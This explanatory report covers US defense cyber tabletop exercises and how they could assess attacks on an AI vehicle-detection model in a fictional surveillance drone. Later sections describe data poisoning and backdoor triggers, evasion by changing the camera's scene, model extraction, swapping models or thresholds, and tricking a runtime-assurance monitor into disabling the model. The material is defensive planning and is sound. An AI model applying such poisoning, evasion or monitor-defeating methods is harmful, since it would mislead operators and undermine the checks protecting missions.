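# Cyber Tabletop Exercises for AI-Enabled Weapon Systems

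## What a cyber tabletop is, and how an AI-enabled weapon can be attacked

A cyber tabletop is a planning exercise in which people talk through cyberattacks on a military system during a hypothetical mission. The US Defense Department uses it to find out which attacks could make the mission fail, ideally before anyone builds or tests the system. Operators and engineers explain how they would run the mission, and cyber specialists explain how they would disrupt it. The group then judges how feasible each attack is and how much it would harm the mission. The exercise produces a ranking of the risks and recommendations on what to test, fix and study further.

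The ranking is needed because a networked weapon has more possible weaknesses than any test team has time to try. A weakness found late leads to an expensive redesign or a vulnerable weapon in the field. The method suits business and logistics systems as well as weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021). Because a tabletop needs no hardware, a program can hold one while the design exists only as diagrams and repeat it as the design develops, starting each time from the previous findings.

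Participants consider what an enemy could do, rather than what any particular enemy is planning. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), the current handbook for the exercise, gives the primary goal as identifying the systems and technologies that an attacker could target to seriously affect a mission. (The Defense Department calls itself the Department of War in its 2026 documents.) Participants take this approach partly because intelligence officers often have little they can provide about threats to a given weapon. Under this approach, an attack can rank high before anyone has seen an enemy use it. The department acknowledges that participants produce a representative set of plausible attacks, not a complete list, and that later testing has to fill the gaps.

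### From a Navy method to a department-wide one

According to an undated webcast description on BrightTALK, the cyber tabletop began in 2014 as a response to scanning tools and checklists that produced enormous lists of possible vulnerabilities without showing which ones could make a mission fail. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Guidebook* (2018) credits the original work to the Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and tests Navy aircraft, together with the department's Test Resource Management Center and its National Cyber Range, a facility that builds replica networks for testing. The guidebook also cites a handbook that the Navy command wrote in September 2016.

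A month after that handbook came out, the range's deputy director presented the method to a conference of engineers. *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016) described a cheap, low-technology wargame for sorting threats into those that testers must test against, those that need detailed analysis first, and those that pose too little risk to the mission to test.

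The use of cyber tabletops spread quickly. In *Closing Gaps in Cybersecurity Developmental Test and Evaluation*, Ambroso (2017) counted 16 exercises and more than 480 people trained by November 2017, although only about 60 of them were fully certified to run an exercise alone. Ambroso, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the department, also wrote that people had applied the tabletop idea to cybersecurity inconsistently until then. That probably helps explain why the department wanted a common guide.

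It issued version 1.0 in July 2018 and version 2.0, an update to match current practice, in September 2021. Version 3.0 followed in October 2025, to fit a departmental manual that had not yet been published. Version 3.1, dated March 5, 2026, mostly changes names to reflect the manual's final number and the department's new title.

An earlier departmental instruction required programs to carry out mission-based cyber risk assessments, which judge a cyber weakness by its effect on a mission. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) (DoW Manual 5000.103), in effect since February 25, 2026, sets the minimum that such an assessment must contain. Planners must start from current details of the system and its critical functions, threat intelligence, known vulnerabilities, earlier test results, the incident response plan, and the mission itself. They also need a description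 of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could get at the system. They must then analyze possible attack paths, assess the risk that each fault or exploit poses to the mission, and hold a wargame that includes operators, design engineers, and people who attack and defend networks. These requirements also cover prototypes and fielded weapons that undergo changes.

The manual gives the cyber tabletop as one example of a suitable method, and programs may choose another. The Department of War says in its guide that the tabletop meets the manual's minimum requirements at a lower cost than the alternatives.

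Engineers and analysts have to map the attack surface, identify the critical components, and assess the threat separately, then bring the results to the exercise, because the steps of a tabletop do not include this work. If a weapon contains AI, for example, and the engineers leave its training data off their map of the attack surface, nobody at the table is likely to attack that data.

### How a model learns

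AI here means machine learning. The part that learns is the model, a program whose behavior developers derive from data instead of writing out as rules. (Testers also use "model" to mean a simulation.) Rules work well for calculating a flight path but badly for telling a truck from a missile launcher in an aerial photograph, because no one can list every way the two might look different.

To train the AI in a fictional armed drone that searches roads for enemy vehicles, developers collect 100,000 aerial images (an illustrative figure) and have people mark every vehicle and its type. The images are the training data, and the marks are the labels.

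Training is a long series of small corrections. The model starts out as a formula with a vast number of adjustable values, its parameters. Models that interpret images may have hundreds of millions of them, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out. Training software runs an image through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and shifts the parameters so that the answer would have come out a little closer. It goes through the collection this way many times, trying to make the average penalty for wrong answers as small as it can:

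$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is one image and $y_i$ is its label. $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the answer departs from the label. The training software uses only this penalty to measure how good an answer is, so the model will pick up any regularity in the images that lowers it, sensible or not. If most of the launchers in the collection stand in snow, the model may come to treat snow as part of a launcher.

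Developers use some of the data, the validation set, to check progress and steer the training. They hold back another part, typically 10 to 30 percent, until the end, when they use it to test the model on images it has never processed. Once the results satisfy them, they fix the parameters and install the model in the drone, where it receives new, unlabeled images and returns an answer for each. Some systems continue learning in service, but the drone's model doesn't change until its developers retrain it.

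An error in such a model differs from an ordinary software bug. When a navigation program miscalculates a position, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code, correct them and check the correction. But when the drone's model mistakes a bus for a launcher, every line of code may be working as intended. The mistake comes from the combined effect of millions of parameters, hardly any of which means anything on its own. Developers can retrain the model on more pictures of buses, which may fix the problem but may also move some of the errors elsewhere.

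For this reason developers describe a model's errors statistically, for example by saying that it finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in the test images (again an illustrative figure). This average gives little indication of which five vehicles the model will miss next time. The Department of Defense's AI testing guidebook illustrates the problem with a comparison from aviation. Testers know from physics that an aircraft's behavior can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they know where to look. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the equivalent trouble lies. Tiny changes in an image can produce a sharply different answer, and a model can fail under conditions that lie between two it handled well in testing. The department therefore expects testers to measure average performance separately from worst-case performance, which is what mainly interests an attacker.

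### Where the model sits in a weapon

A model in a weapon is one part of a larger system. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) describe the usual arrangement in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, based on their work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. A sensor captures data, software prepares the data for the model, and the model computes a result. The system may store that result or process it further. Then either a display shows it to someone who makes a decision, or the machine acts on it.

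The fictional drone's sensor is a camera. Onboard software resizes each frame and passes it to the model, which draws a box around every vehicle it finds and attaches a type and a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.91". The ground station shows the operator only boxes that score above some threshold. A human operator then decides whether to look closer, report the vehicle or attack it, but works from an image in which the model has already picked out vehicles. A launcher that the model misses gets no box, and a busy operator may never look at that part of the image.

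Some ways of corrupting this chain are ordinary computer intrusions. Smith and colleagues note that an attacker could swap the saved model for another or change a setting, such as the threshold at which the system takes an action. Someone who gets into the ground station can blind the drone by raising its threshold far enough, without knowing anything about machine learning. Cyber specialists at a tabletop would be familiar with that kind of attack.

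There is also an earlier chain of data collection, labeling and training, completed before the drone existed as a weapon. Smith and colleagues warn that an assessor can hardly reconstruct the decisions made during these steps from the deployed system alone.

### Attacks on what the model has learned

The less familiar attacks exploit the machine learning, for example by poisoning a model, evading it or stealing it. Smith and colleagues treat these attacks as an addition to a normal cyber assessment.

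Data poisoning takes place before the mission, sometimes years before. The attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from, the $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the formula, so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker needs access to the training data, perhaps in a public image collection or at the company that labels it, but not to the drone. One variety plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the image contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular marking on a vehicle's roof.

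Evasion happens during the mission and can work even if nothing was wrong with the model's training. The attacker changes the model's input, without altering its parameters, so that it gives the wrong answer. This may not require any connection to the drone's computers, because changing the scene in front of the camera, for instance by altering a vehicle's appearance, can be enough.

Model extraction can happen at any time once the model exists. The attacker collects inputs and the model's outputs, then uses them to reconstruct the model or build a useful imitation of it. This requires a way to submit images and see the results, such as a captured drone or an exposed test interface. Extraction does not itself damage a mission, but it gives the attacker a surrogate model on which to prepare and rehearse other attacks.

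In its manual, the Department of War already expects planners to consider poisoning and extraction when they describe an attack surface. The tabletop, however, was developed around networks. In its attacks, the attacker gets into a system (access), moves through it (pivot) and causes the intended harm (effect). The Department insists in its guide that the access and pivot points be realistic, and it wants teams to identify ports, services and protocols. It warns that without this realism, testers cannot derive anything to test and the exercise is ineffective.

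It is unclear whether an exercise built around breaking into networks can rank attacks on a model's learned behavior. Repainting a truck to fool a drone's model requires no network access. A corrupted image may have entered a public collection of training images before the drone program had a contract, and a stolen model doesn't affect any mission until somebody uses it.

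## How the exercise runs, from choosing the teams to the table of attacks

A cyber tabletop takes months, although most participants meet for only a few days. The Department of War's guide divides the work into four steps: preparation (30 to 60 days), the exercise (3 to 5 days), analysis (30 to 60 days), and reporting, which varies in length. A much smaller group does the work before and after the exercise. It decides what the participants will discuss and later turns the notes of their discussion into a ranking.

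### Choosing the teams

Preparation can start once a program's leaders have agreed to the exercise and its cyber working group, which plans the program's cyber testing, has chosen a mission to study and a classification level. The Department of War suggests working at the Secret level even when the design documents are unclassified, because nobody yet knows how sensitive the weaknesses will be. This excludes people without clearances, even those who know a component best.

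The participants form three teams. The control team plans the exercise, recruits the other participants, keeps the discussion moving and reports the results. It includes the leaders of the other two teams, the notetakers and, ideally, a facilitator who has taken part in earlier tabletops. The department recommends at least four notetakers for exercises with more than 25 participants. Participants say their assigned number when they speak, because a number is quicker to write down than a name. A notetaker may stop the discussion at any point to ask what somebody meant.

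The operational team carries out the mission on paper. It includes the people who will use, maintain and defend the system, and the engineers and contractors who know how it works. They explain each task in the mission, describe what they would do if something went wrong, and judge how a successful attack would affect the team's chances of completing the mission.

The opposing team devises the attacks. A workshop description from NICCS, a US government website for cybersecurity training and careers, gives the three teams the customary wargaming colors of white, blue and red. The Department of War recommends only four to eight people for the opposing team. A small team can manage because it doesn't have to build or launch anything, and the exercise has time for only a few dozen attacks. A team of six might prepare about six attacks each. An engineer or tester who knows the weapon may serve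 on both sides, so the team can also draw on that person's knowledge.

Even a small team must know how attackers approach each technology the weapon uses, such as radio links, cloud services and specialized onboard software. The department's list of suitable members includes cryptographers, electronic warfare testers and penetration testers (who break into systems with permission to find their weaknesses), but not machine learning specialists.

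The department considers the opposing team's leader the most important person in the exercise, although in one passage it makes an exception for the notetakers. The leader takes part in all four steps. He or she requests documents, sets the attackers' objectives, and chooses the order of the attacks and how much the audience hears about each. When the operators reveal a better target during the discussion, the leader changes the attack accordingly. Afterwards the leader proposes the likelihood scores and writes the attack stories for the final briefings. The treatment of an unfamiliar kind of attack therefore depends on one person's judgment at several points. The department wants a leader with experience of both attack and defense who has served on opposing teams before and can explain an attack from an operator's point of view.

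### Setting the mission

The operational team's leader writes the mission first because the attackers need a target. The Department of War illustrates this with a fictional drone unit, the Unmanned Soldier Support System–Airborne (USSS-A). Its drones carry out surveillance, and nothing in their description involves machine learning, so the example shows how the method works on a conventional system.

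The unit has to watch a hostile training camp called Mordor for 24 hours and send live surveillance to allied forces, because a wanted leader named Sauron may visit. Two drones take turns. Each flies for about half an hour from its base, the Shire, spends up to six hours over the camp and flies home. Maintainers then have at most five hours to get the drone ready to fly again. The unit has four drones, but only two work, and it needs 18 hours to return a drone to service after a maintenance failure.

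Such details determine how much harm an attack can do. While one drone spends six hours over the camp, the other needs half an hour to fly home, up to five hours of maintenance and half an hour to fly back. That can take the full six hours, which leaves no slack in the schedule. If an attacker uses a false fault to trick the maintainers into grounding one drone, the camp would go unobserved for up to six hours between the other drone's visits. With four working drones, the same false fault would have little effect.

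The control team also decides which systems the attackers may target. For USSS-A, these are the drones, the ground mission management system, a portable terminal that can receive a drone's data and control it, and the landing system. Air traffic control and the airborne warning aircraft are out of scope. Participants assume that the satellite links and NATO's secure network work perfectly, so they don't spend time on attacks against them. The department acknowledges that such boundaries are sometimes a compromise, depending on how mature the design is, which specialists can attend and how long they have. Excluded systems may need their own tabletop.

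The opposing team's leader then defines the opposing mission, which for USSS-A is to prevent the unit from capturing useful video of the visiting leader. The attackers succeed if the video never arrives, arrives too late, shows the wrong place or no longer shows what the camera recorded. They have some help from a nation-state and an insider at the base, and they try to stay hidden. They may tamper with supplies but are not allowed to shoot at the drones or jam their signals.

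The leader divides this aim into smaller missions along a kill chain, the sequence of steps in an attack. The attacker first gathers information and prepares tools, then gains access, pivots, sets up a channel to control the tools remotely, and causes an effect, which can be data theft as well as damage. The department offers eight kinds of opposing mission as a starting point. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

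| Mission | Objective | Possible example for USSS-A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Get into a system to prepare an attack | Infect a laptop used for maintenance |
| 2. Pivot | Move through the network | Get from the laptop to a drone's onboard computer |
| 3. Deny | Prevent communication | Cut the link between drone and ground |
| 4. Deceive | Alter data messages | Change the surveillance data |
| 5. Degrade | Make sensors and subsystems less effective | Reduce the quality of the camera's picture |
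| 6. Disrupt | Introduce false faults that make the crew abort | Trigger a false engine warning |
| 7. Destroy | Cause the loss of data, systems or life | Erase the recordings |
| 8. Exfiltrate | Send data out without detection | Pass the flight schedule to the camp |

The opposing team then proposes several attacks for each mission, so the list of missions strongly influences which attacks participants discuss. Programs may change the list to suit the weapon. A program that wanted to discuss attacks on a model could add a mission devoted to them.

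Before the exercise, the opposing team also studies the system. It asks engineers which operating systems the equipment runs, how updates reach it, which devices connect to it, whether it has USB ports, and what would happen to the mission if each part failed. The department advises limiting the documents to what the imagined enemy could plausibly obtain. A rival major power could obtain far more than a criminal gang. The department also recommends separate technical meetings and visits to laboratories or factories. Without them, the opposing team may spend the exercise asking about protocols and software versions while the operators wait.

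By the end of preparation, the control team should have approved the two missions, fixed the scope, summarized the documents, invited the participants, and drafted the scales for scoring likelihood and mission impact.

### Talking through an attack

The exercise opens with a kickoff of a day or a day and a half, mostly briefings on the system, the missions and the rules. The operational and opposing teams then work separately. The operational team draws up a timeline of every essential task, from planning to the last maintenance check, and lists the systems and data flows each task depends on. The opposing team records each attack in a common format that covers its goal, target, expected effect, assumptions, an initial estimate of its likelihood and when it would occur in the mission. The Department of War suggests holding this opening part two to four weeks before the rest of the exercise,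 which gives both teams time to correct their plans.

The main part of the exercise usually lasts one to three days. The operators present their timeline, and the attackers explain their attacks to the group. In one of the department's examples, a maintainer connects a malware-infected maintenance laptop to a drone. The malware alters the surveillance data stored on board, so the ground station and the portable terminal receive false intelligence. The department presents this attack only as a finding at the end of the analysis, so the discussion and table entries that follow are an illustrative reconstruction.

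A member of the opposing team might begin by asking, "What if somebody tampered with the laptop you use between flights?" A maintainer explains who keeps the laptop, how it gets its updates and how long it stays connected. An engineer adds that the drone checks the laptop's identity but not whether the stored data has changed since the camera recorded it. The opposing team member asks whether anyone on the ground would notice. An operator answers that they probably wouldn't, because the crews fully trust the system and its data links, an assumption that the department wrote into the scenario.

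The participants then discuss the mission. If allied forces rely on the live video and the malware changes only stored recordings, they may still see Sauron arrive. The harm is greater if they identify him afterwards from the recordings, or if the drone transmits its stored data while still in the air. Someone asks whether the unit could compare the recordings with the live video, and how long that would take. The attacker may propose a variant in which the malware replaces a recording with footage from an earlier flight. Finally, the opposing team's leader summarizes the attack and its assumptions for the notetakers, and the group moves on.

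Nobody in this conversation explains how the malware works. The presenter may know, and may even have carried out something similar on another system, but the department advises against describing technical details or displaying notes about them. Most participants are not cyber specialists and would struggle to follow. Some details would also raise the classification of the discussion. Operators need to know only that the recording is false to work out how they would respond. They are poorly placed to judge whether the malware could have falsified it, so they depend on the opposing team and on whatever the engineers know about the system's defenses.

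The opposing team's attack must be plausible and look feasible after a detailed review of the system's documents, but the team does not have to prove that it works. If participants complain about a lack of realism, the department tells facilitators to insist on techniques that attackers are known to use, based on experience, intelligence or open sources. Published research on attacking models seems to count as an open source, although a skeptical engineer could object that a laboratory result does not show that attackers use the technique. The department leaves the final answer to testing, which it calls the most effective way to settle doubts about a tabletop's findings.

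The attackers present each effect as a separate attack. In the laptop example, infecting the laptop, reaching the drone and altering the data are three attacks. Separating them makes it possible to look for a defense at each stage and to reuse a stage in other attacks. The same infected laptop could also introduce false faults or erase recordings. But an early stage may look harmless until somebody connects it to the later ones.

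The teams also cooperate more than they would in an ordinary wargame, where one side moves, the other responds, and each tries to win. In a tabletop, the Department of Defense wants the operators to point out weak spots that the attackers have missed. The attackers, in turn, explain possible countermeasures. The department had already listed this exchange of knowledge between computer and mission specialists among the method's benefits in 2021. If the engineers insist that their design is invulnerable, the attackers should soften their language and ask what would happen if an attack succeeded.

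The cooperative format is useful because a team trying to win would have good reason to hide its weaknesses. It also means that the exercise does not test the defenders' skill. When a network defender says the malware would trigger an alarm within minutes, the others can question the claim but cannot test it.

### How many attacks fit into the exercise

According to the Department of War, it takes up to 20 minutes on average to describe and debate an attack. That makes three an hour. If the participants spend two days on attacks and work for six hours each day (an assumption, since the department does not fix the length of a day), they can get through

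$$2 \times 6 \times \frac{60}{20} = 36$$

attacks. One day would be enough for 18 and three days for 54. The real number may be lower, because in the department's sample schedules the same days include briefings and a discussion of lessons learned, and every variant that comes up along the way uses some of the time. Quick agreement on the simpler attacks would raise it.

Thirty-six attacks is a small number for a weapon of any complexity. The USSS-A example has four systems in scope and eight kinds of opposing mission, which makes 32 combinations, or barely one attack for each. Counting planning, flight and maintenance separately makes 96 combinations. Many of these make little sense, but most of the sensible ones allow more than one attack.

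This is why the exercise can produce only a representative set of attacks. The set is not a random sample, because the opposing team picks the attacks it thinks worth discussing, based on what its members know and what the documents contain. If 10 of the 36 attacks turn out to be serious, it doesn't follow that the same share of all possible attacks would be. And if none of the 36 targets a particular component, that component may be safe, or nobody in the room may have known how to attack it.

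There is some evidence that discussion turns up things engineers had overlooked. The department reports that its early tabletops revealed USB drives as a threat nobody had considered, which led to new protections. The specialists on the opposing teams, however, were already familiar with USB drives as a tool.

### From notes to the analysis table

After the exercise, most participants leave and those who stay begin the analysis, which the Department of War describes as the most important and most laborious part of a tabletop. A data analyst first takes up to three weeks to sort the notes into the analysis table, a spreadsheet with one row for each attack or significant variant. The left columns describe the attack and its consequences, the middle columns give the reasoning behind its likelihood score, and the right columns list defenses, recommendations and open questions.

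The laptop attack takes up three rows. The table below shows these rows as columns and leaves out the scores. The wording is illustrative, except for the recommendation in the last column, which follows the department's own.

| | M1A1V1 (access) | M2A1V1 (pivot) | M4A1V1 (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take control of a maintenance laptop | Reach the drone's onboard computer | Make the surveillance data misleading |
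| Assumptions | An insider can handle the laptop | Maintainers connect it to the drone | Malware is already on the drone |
| Time in the mission | Before the first flight | Maintenance between flights | Next flight |
| Result for the system | Malware on the laptop | Malware on the drone | False data in onboard storage |
| Operational impact | No entry | No entry | Allied forces may fail to identify Sauron |
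| Defenses in place | Locked storage | Check of the laptop's identity | None found |
| Recommendation | Find out who can handle the laptop | Analyze the connection further | Test whether malware from the laptop can alter the data |

Each identifier gives the number of the opposing mission, the attack within that mission and the variant of the attack. M4A1V1 is the first variant of the first attack in mission 4, and the version that replaces the recording with older footage would be M4A1V2. The numbers apply only within one exercise, so anyone comparing two tabletops needs both lists of missions. For example, mission 2 is the pivot in the department's list of eight, but in its example risk matrix M2A1V1 is an attack that leaves the system unable to perform its mission.

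The access and pivot rows have no mission impact score because the mission is still running normally. The laptop and the drone are infected, but the video is still good. Only the third row describes something that could keep the allies from identifying their target. Analysts usually keep access and pivot attacks on a separate sheet. They still score how likely these attacks are to work, and they may lower an effect's score if the access it depends on is hard to achieve.

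For conventional attacks, this division saves work because analysts need to describe an infected laptop only once, even though a dozen effects may depend on it. If the program then finds a way to protect the laptop, they can trace which effects an attacker can no longer cause through it, but only if someone has recorded the connections, for instance by listing M1A1V1 and M2A1V1 among the assumptions of M4A1V1.

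### Three working meetings

The analysts usually hold three working meetings, of up to three days each, with the team leaders and the operators, engineers and attackers who showed during the exercise that they knew the subject. At the first meeting they check the rows against the notes and combine or split attacks as needed. They also list the questions that nobody could answer in the room, such as whether the drone really lacks a check on its stored data. Each question goes to a named person with a deadline. As homework, the operational team's leader scores mission impact and the opposing team's leader scores likelihood. Both must write down their reasons, and the Department of War does not accept "easy" or "moderate" alone as an explanation of likelihood.

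At the second meeting, two to three weeks later, the group goes through the table row by row and accepts or changes the scores. It also looks for areas that the exercise missed. The department advises against adding attacks at this stage and tells analysts to record the gaps as recommendations for future work. If nobody raised an attack on the training data earlier, it can appear in the results only as a gap, without a score or a place on the risk matrix.

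Members of the operational team who weren't at the meetings then get about a week to correct the table, while the control team's leader drafts recommendations with the program's staff. After another two to three weeks, participants in the third meeting settle where each attack belongs on the risk matrix and decide whether to test the attack, accept the risk, reduce it or study it further.

If the data analyst needs the full three weeks and every meeting lasts three days, the analysis takes 58 to 72 days, so a program that uses all the time allowed for each part will overrun the 60-day estimate. For programs without a deadline, the department suggests one meeting a month, which would take longer. It also warns that memories fade as the analysis goes on, and this affects the scores. The table contains what people said about an attack, but the analysts may need to remember how sure those people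 sounded.

### Reporting the results

In the final step, the control team's leader and senior program staff decide which risks and recommendations deserve attention first. They prepare a technical briefing for engineers and testers and a shorter one for the program's leadership, in language that a soldier without cyber training can follow.

The opposing team's leader then selects several of the attacks that the teams discussed separately and arranges them into a vignette, a short account of how an enemy might combine them. Most of the audience sees a whole attack from beginning to end for the first time in these vignettes. One vignette for USSS-A could begin with the insider and the laptop, continue through the maintenance stop and end with allied forces studying a false recording while Sauron leaves the camp. The Department of War allows several effects to occur at once in a vignette, but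 not during the exercise itself.

The cyber working group receives the complete table and all the notes, and uses them to plan tests and prepare the next tabletop. If the program has to examine more missions or systems, the department recommends holding those exercises close together so that the findings apply to the same version of the weapon.

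## Describing the AI system to the teams before the exercise

Before a cyber tabletop begins, an engineer briefs the teams on each system in scope. According to the Department of War's guide, this briefing should cover at least the system's functions, network diagrams and data flows, ports and protocols, hardware and software versions, maintenance arrangements, known vulnerabilities and existing protections. An engineer could complete every item for a drone with AI on board and mention the model only once, as a file with a version number. The guide's instructions for preparing an exercise don't mention AI or machine learning.

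### What the official guidance covers

The Department of Defense left AI-specific cyber risks out of its February 2025 AI testing guidebook and promised to cover them in version 3.0 of its guidebook on cyber developmental test and evaluation (DT&E), the testing done while a system is in development. Version 3.0 came out in June 2025 and left AI to a separate appendix. In *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, a briefing from the department's testing office, Sarah Standard (2025) listed an online "Appendix M: Cyber DT&E for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems", planned for August 2025. It is unclear whether the department has published it.

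Two Department of Defense documents cover related subjects. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a July 2025 guide covers managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems from acquisition to disposal. The AI testing guidebook is probably more useful for preparing a tabletop, even though it is for testers.

In that guidebook, the Department of Defense tells testers to check that training data are correct, properly labeled, relevant to the mission, sufficient in quantity and variety, and free from poisoning. It suggests plots and statistical summaries that can reveal outliers and formatting errors. These probably catch accidental errors better than poisoned data that an attacker has carefully made to look normal. The department also acknowledged that it had issued no official guidance on how programs should meet its requirements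 for approving such data.

The department recommends that developers write a data card and a model card. The data card records where the data came from, when and why it was collected, what the labels mean, how the developers processed the data, and whether they added artificial examples. The model card describes the model's type, intended use and known shortcomings. A control team should ask for both cards at the start of preparation because they contain answers to several of the opposing team's questions.

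To prepare for deliberate attacks, the department wants testers to describe the likely threats to the whole system and to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model fail. It also recommends searching for the model's worst errors by using each test result to choose the next input. These steps can show that a model fails, but not whether the failure would matter to a mission, which is what a tabletop is meant to examine.

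Some programs will have trouble getting the information. The Department of War warns that standard contract language on "data" may not include training data, and language on "software" may not include the model. In some systems, the government cannot submit inputs to the model separately from the rest of the weapon. A program that lacks information can still hold a tabletop, because the department allows assumptions where a design is immature or documents are missing. The notetakers should record which answers were assumptions, because a high-ranking attack may depend on one of them.

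### A surveillance drone that finds vehicles

Suppose the USSS-A unit equips its surveillance drones with the vehicle-finding model described earlier. The model is an invented addition to the department's scenario, and every detail and figure about it below is illustrative.

The unit still watches Mordor for 24 hours, but it now expects Sauron to arrive in a convoy with a truck-mounted missile launcher. The ground mission management system displays the model's boxes that score at least 0.60 and sounds an alert for a launcher. The operator then zooms in and notifies allied forces if the vehicle seems to belong to the convoy. The drone also transmits the full video, so a launcher the model misses still appears on the screen, but without a box or an alert.

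Two people watched the video before the unit had the model. Now one person watches it while also preparing the next flight. The engineers would probably leave this staffing change out of a technical briefing, but it largely determines how much harm a missed launcher can do.

All the drones carry the same model. In the original scenario, a false fault grounds one working drone while the other can still fly. A flaw in the model's parameters affects both, and repairing the two broken drones would not help because they have the same flaw.

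### What the briefing must add

The table lists seven additions to the briefing, with a question that each would answer for the opposing team.

| Addition | Question from the opposing team | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and labelers | Who could change what the model learns from? | 60,000 images from a public collection, 30,000 from earlier flights and 10,000 made by computer; a contractor labeled the real ones |
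| Pretrained parts | Did anyone outside the program build part of the model? | A university trained the starting network on everyday photographs and published it |
| Place of training | Which computers would we need to get into? | Rented cloud computers that six developers can use |
| Route of updates | How would an altered model reach the drone, and how long would it stay? | Through the maintenance laptop, every three months |
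| Outputs and recipients | What can we observe, and whom can we mislead? | The ground system receives boxes, types and scores; portable terminals show boxes and types |
| Error rates by condition | When does the model already fail? | It misses 2 percent of vehicles in open daylight and 14 percent at dusk |
| Behavior when unsure | What happens if we confuse the model? | The drone hides all boxes and the operator searches by eye |

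Pretrained parts are easy to overlook. Developers often take a network somebody else trained for another purpose and adjust it with their own images, because this takes less data than training from scratch. The drone program's data card would describe its 100,000 images but might leave out the photographs the university used to train the original network. An enemy could also download that network and use it to build a surrogate model.

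The route of updates matters partly because the existing protections have limits. Suppose the developers attach a digital signature to each new model so that the drone can check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. This would stop an insider from swapping the model on the maintenance laptop. But if the developers had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned images, they would sign it themselves and the drone would accept it.

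The engineers should also say exactly what each recipient gets. An enemy who captured a portable terminal would learn more about the model, and could copy it more easily, if the terminal displayed confidence scores rather than only boxes.

### Error rates and doubtful cases

A single accuracy figure is a poor description of a model. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would almost always be right and would be useless. Testers therefore report at least two other measures:

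$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

For the drone, $TP$ (true positives) is the number of vehicles that the model finds, $FN$ (false negatives) is the number that it misses, and $FP$ (false positives) is the number of boxes it draws around something else. Recall is the share of vehicles that get a box, and precision is the share of boxes that contain a vehicle. The engineers might present these test results:

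| Condition | Vehicles | Found | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, daylight | 600 | 588 | 30 | 98% | 95% |
| Partial tree cover, daylight | 300 | 276 | 45 | 92% | 86% |
| Dusk | 100 | 86 | 35 | 86% | 71% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 110 | 95% | 90% |

The model's overall recall is 95 percent, but it misses vehicles seven times as often at dusk as on open ground in daylight. An enemy who knew this could bring the convoy in at dusk without a cyberattack. Precision at dusk matters to the operators because almost three boxes in ten contain no vehicle, and a person who keeps seeing empty boxes may start to ignore them. The dusk test included only 100 vehicles, so its recall figure is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 91 percent.

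The table has no results for night, although the mission lasts 24 hours. The drone flies at 20,000 feet over a mountain camp at 10,000 feet, and the table doesn't show whether any test images came from similar terrain and distances. The briefing should list these gaps. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), when testers cannot see inside an AI component, its performance in untested situations is unknown.

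The control team has to decide whether the opposing team may see these figures. Under the guide's rule, the opposing team should receive only what the imagined enemy could plausibly obtain, so it could have the public images and the university's network. It might get the error rates only if it assumes a spy at the developer or first describes how the enemy could measure the errors on a stolen or copied model.

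The last item in the briefing is what the system does when the model is unreliable. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor decides from moment to moment whether to use the model or a simpler, more dependable alternative. The monitor might check whether the current image lies outside the range of the training data. In the USSS-A example, the alternative is the operator, who has to search the video without help.

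This gives the opposing team an alternative to making the model overlook the launcher. The enemy could fill the scene with objects strange enough to make the monitor switch the model off, then wait for the operator to get tired. The monitor may also fail to react when it should. A model can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score, so the 0.60 threshold does not guarantee that the operator will get a warning.

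### An attack surface that extends beyond the weapon

The added items enlarge the attack surface. Besides the familiar entry points, an enemy can now affect the drone through the public image collection, the labeling contractor, the university's network, the training computers, and the scene in front of the camera. The first and most important risk in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) is that an attacker will use ordinary system vulnerabilities to reach, manipulate or disable the AI component. The report recommends that cyber testers attack the component's availability, integrity and confidentiality in addition to their usual work.

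The department's existing way of describing an attack surface can include suppliers. Standard presented a table for a fictional emergency-vehicle network, in which each row lists an outside party, its way in, and the first component it could affect. Analysts then rate the technical feasibility of an attack and the threat, each from 1 to 5. Two equipment vendors received a 5 for feasibility because test agencies had already demonstrated attacks through supply chains, and a 5 for threat because intelligence indicated that the enemy had the expertise, motivation and opportunity to carry them out. A USB port that the owners had disabled with epoxy received a 1 for feasibility, even though the enemy was skilled at using USB devices.

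A drone program could add similar rows for its image suppliers and its labeling contractor. In those rows, the first component affected would be the training data, months before a finished model existed. The scene at Mordor is harder to fit into the table. The attack enters as light through the camera, and the columns for access controls would be empty because the camera has to record whatever is in front of it.

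Many of these entry points lie outside the weapon's authorization boundary, which encloses the equipment that an official approves for operation based on its security. The Department of War cautions in its guide that exploring connections beyond this boundary and the program's control may not be feasible. That is reasonable for a satellite network that somebody else owns, but applying it to the drone's model would exclude most attacks involving machine learning from the exercise.

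If the control team defined the system as only the drone, the ground system, the portable terminal and the landing system, the opposing team could still replace the model through the maintenance laptop, change the 0.60 threshold or copy the model from a captured drone. But it could not corrupt the public images, bribe a labeler or break into the training computers. The risk matrix would then show no poisoning attacks from these sources, and a program manager might conclude that the risk was low.

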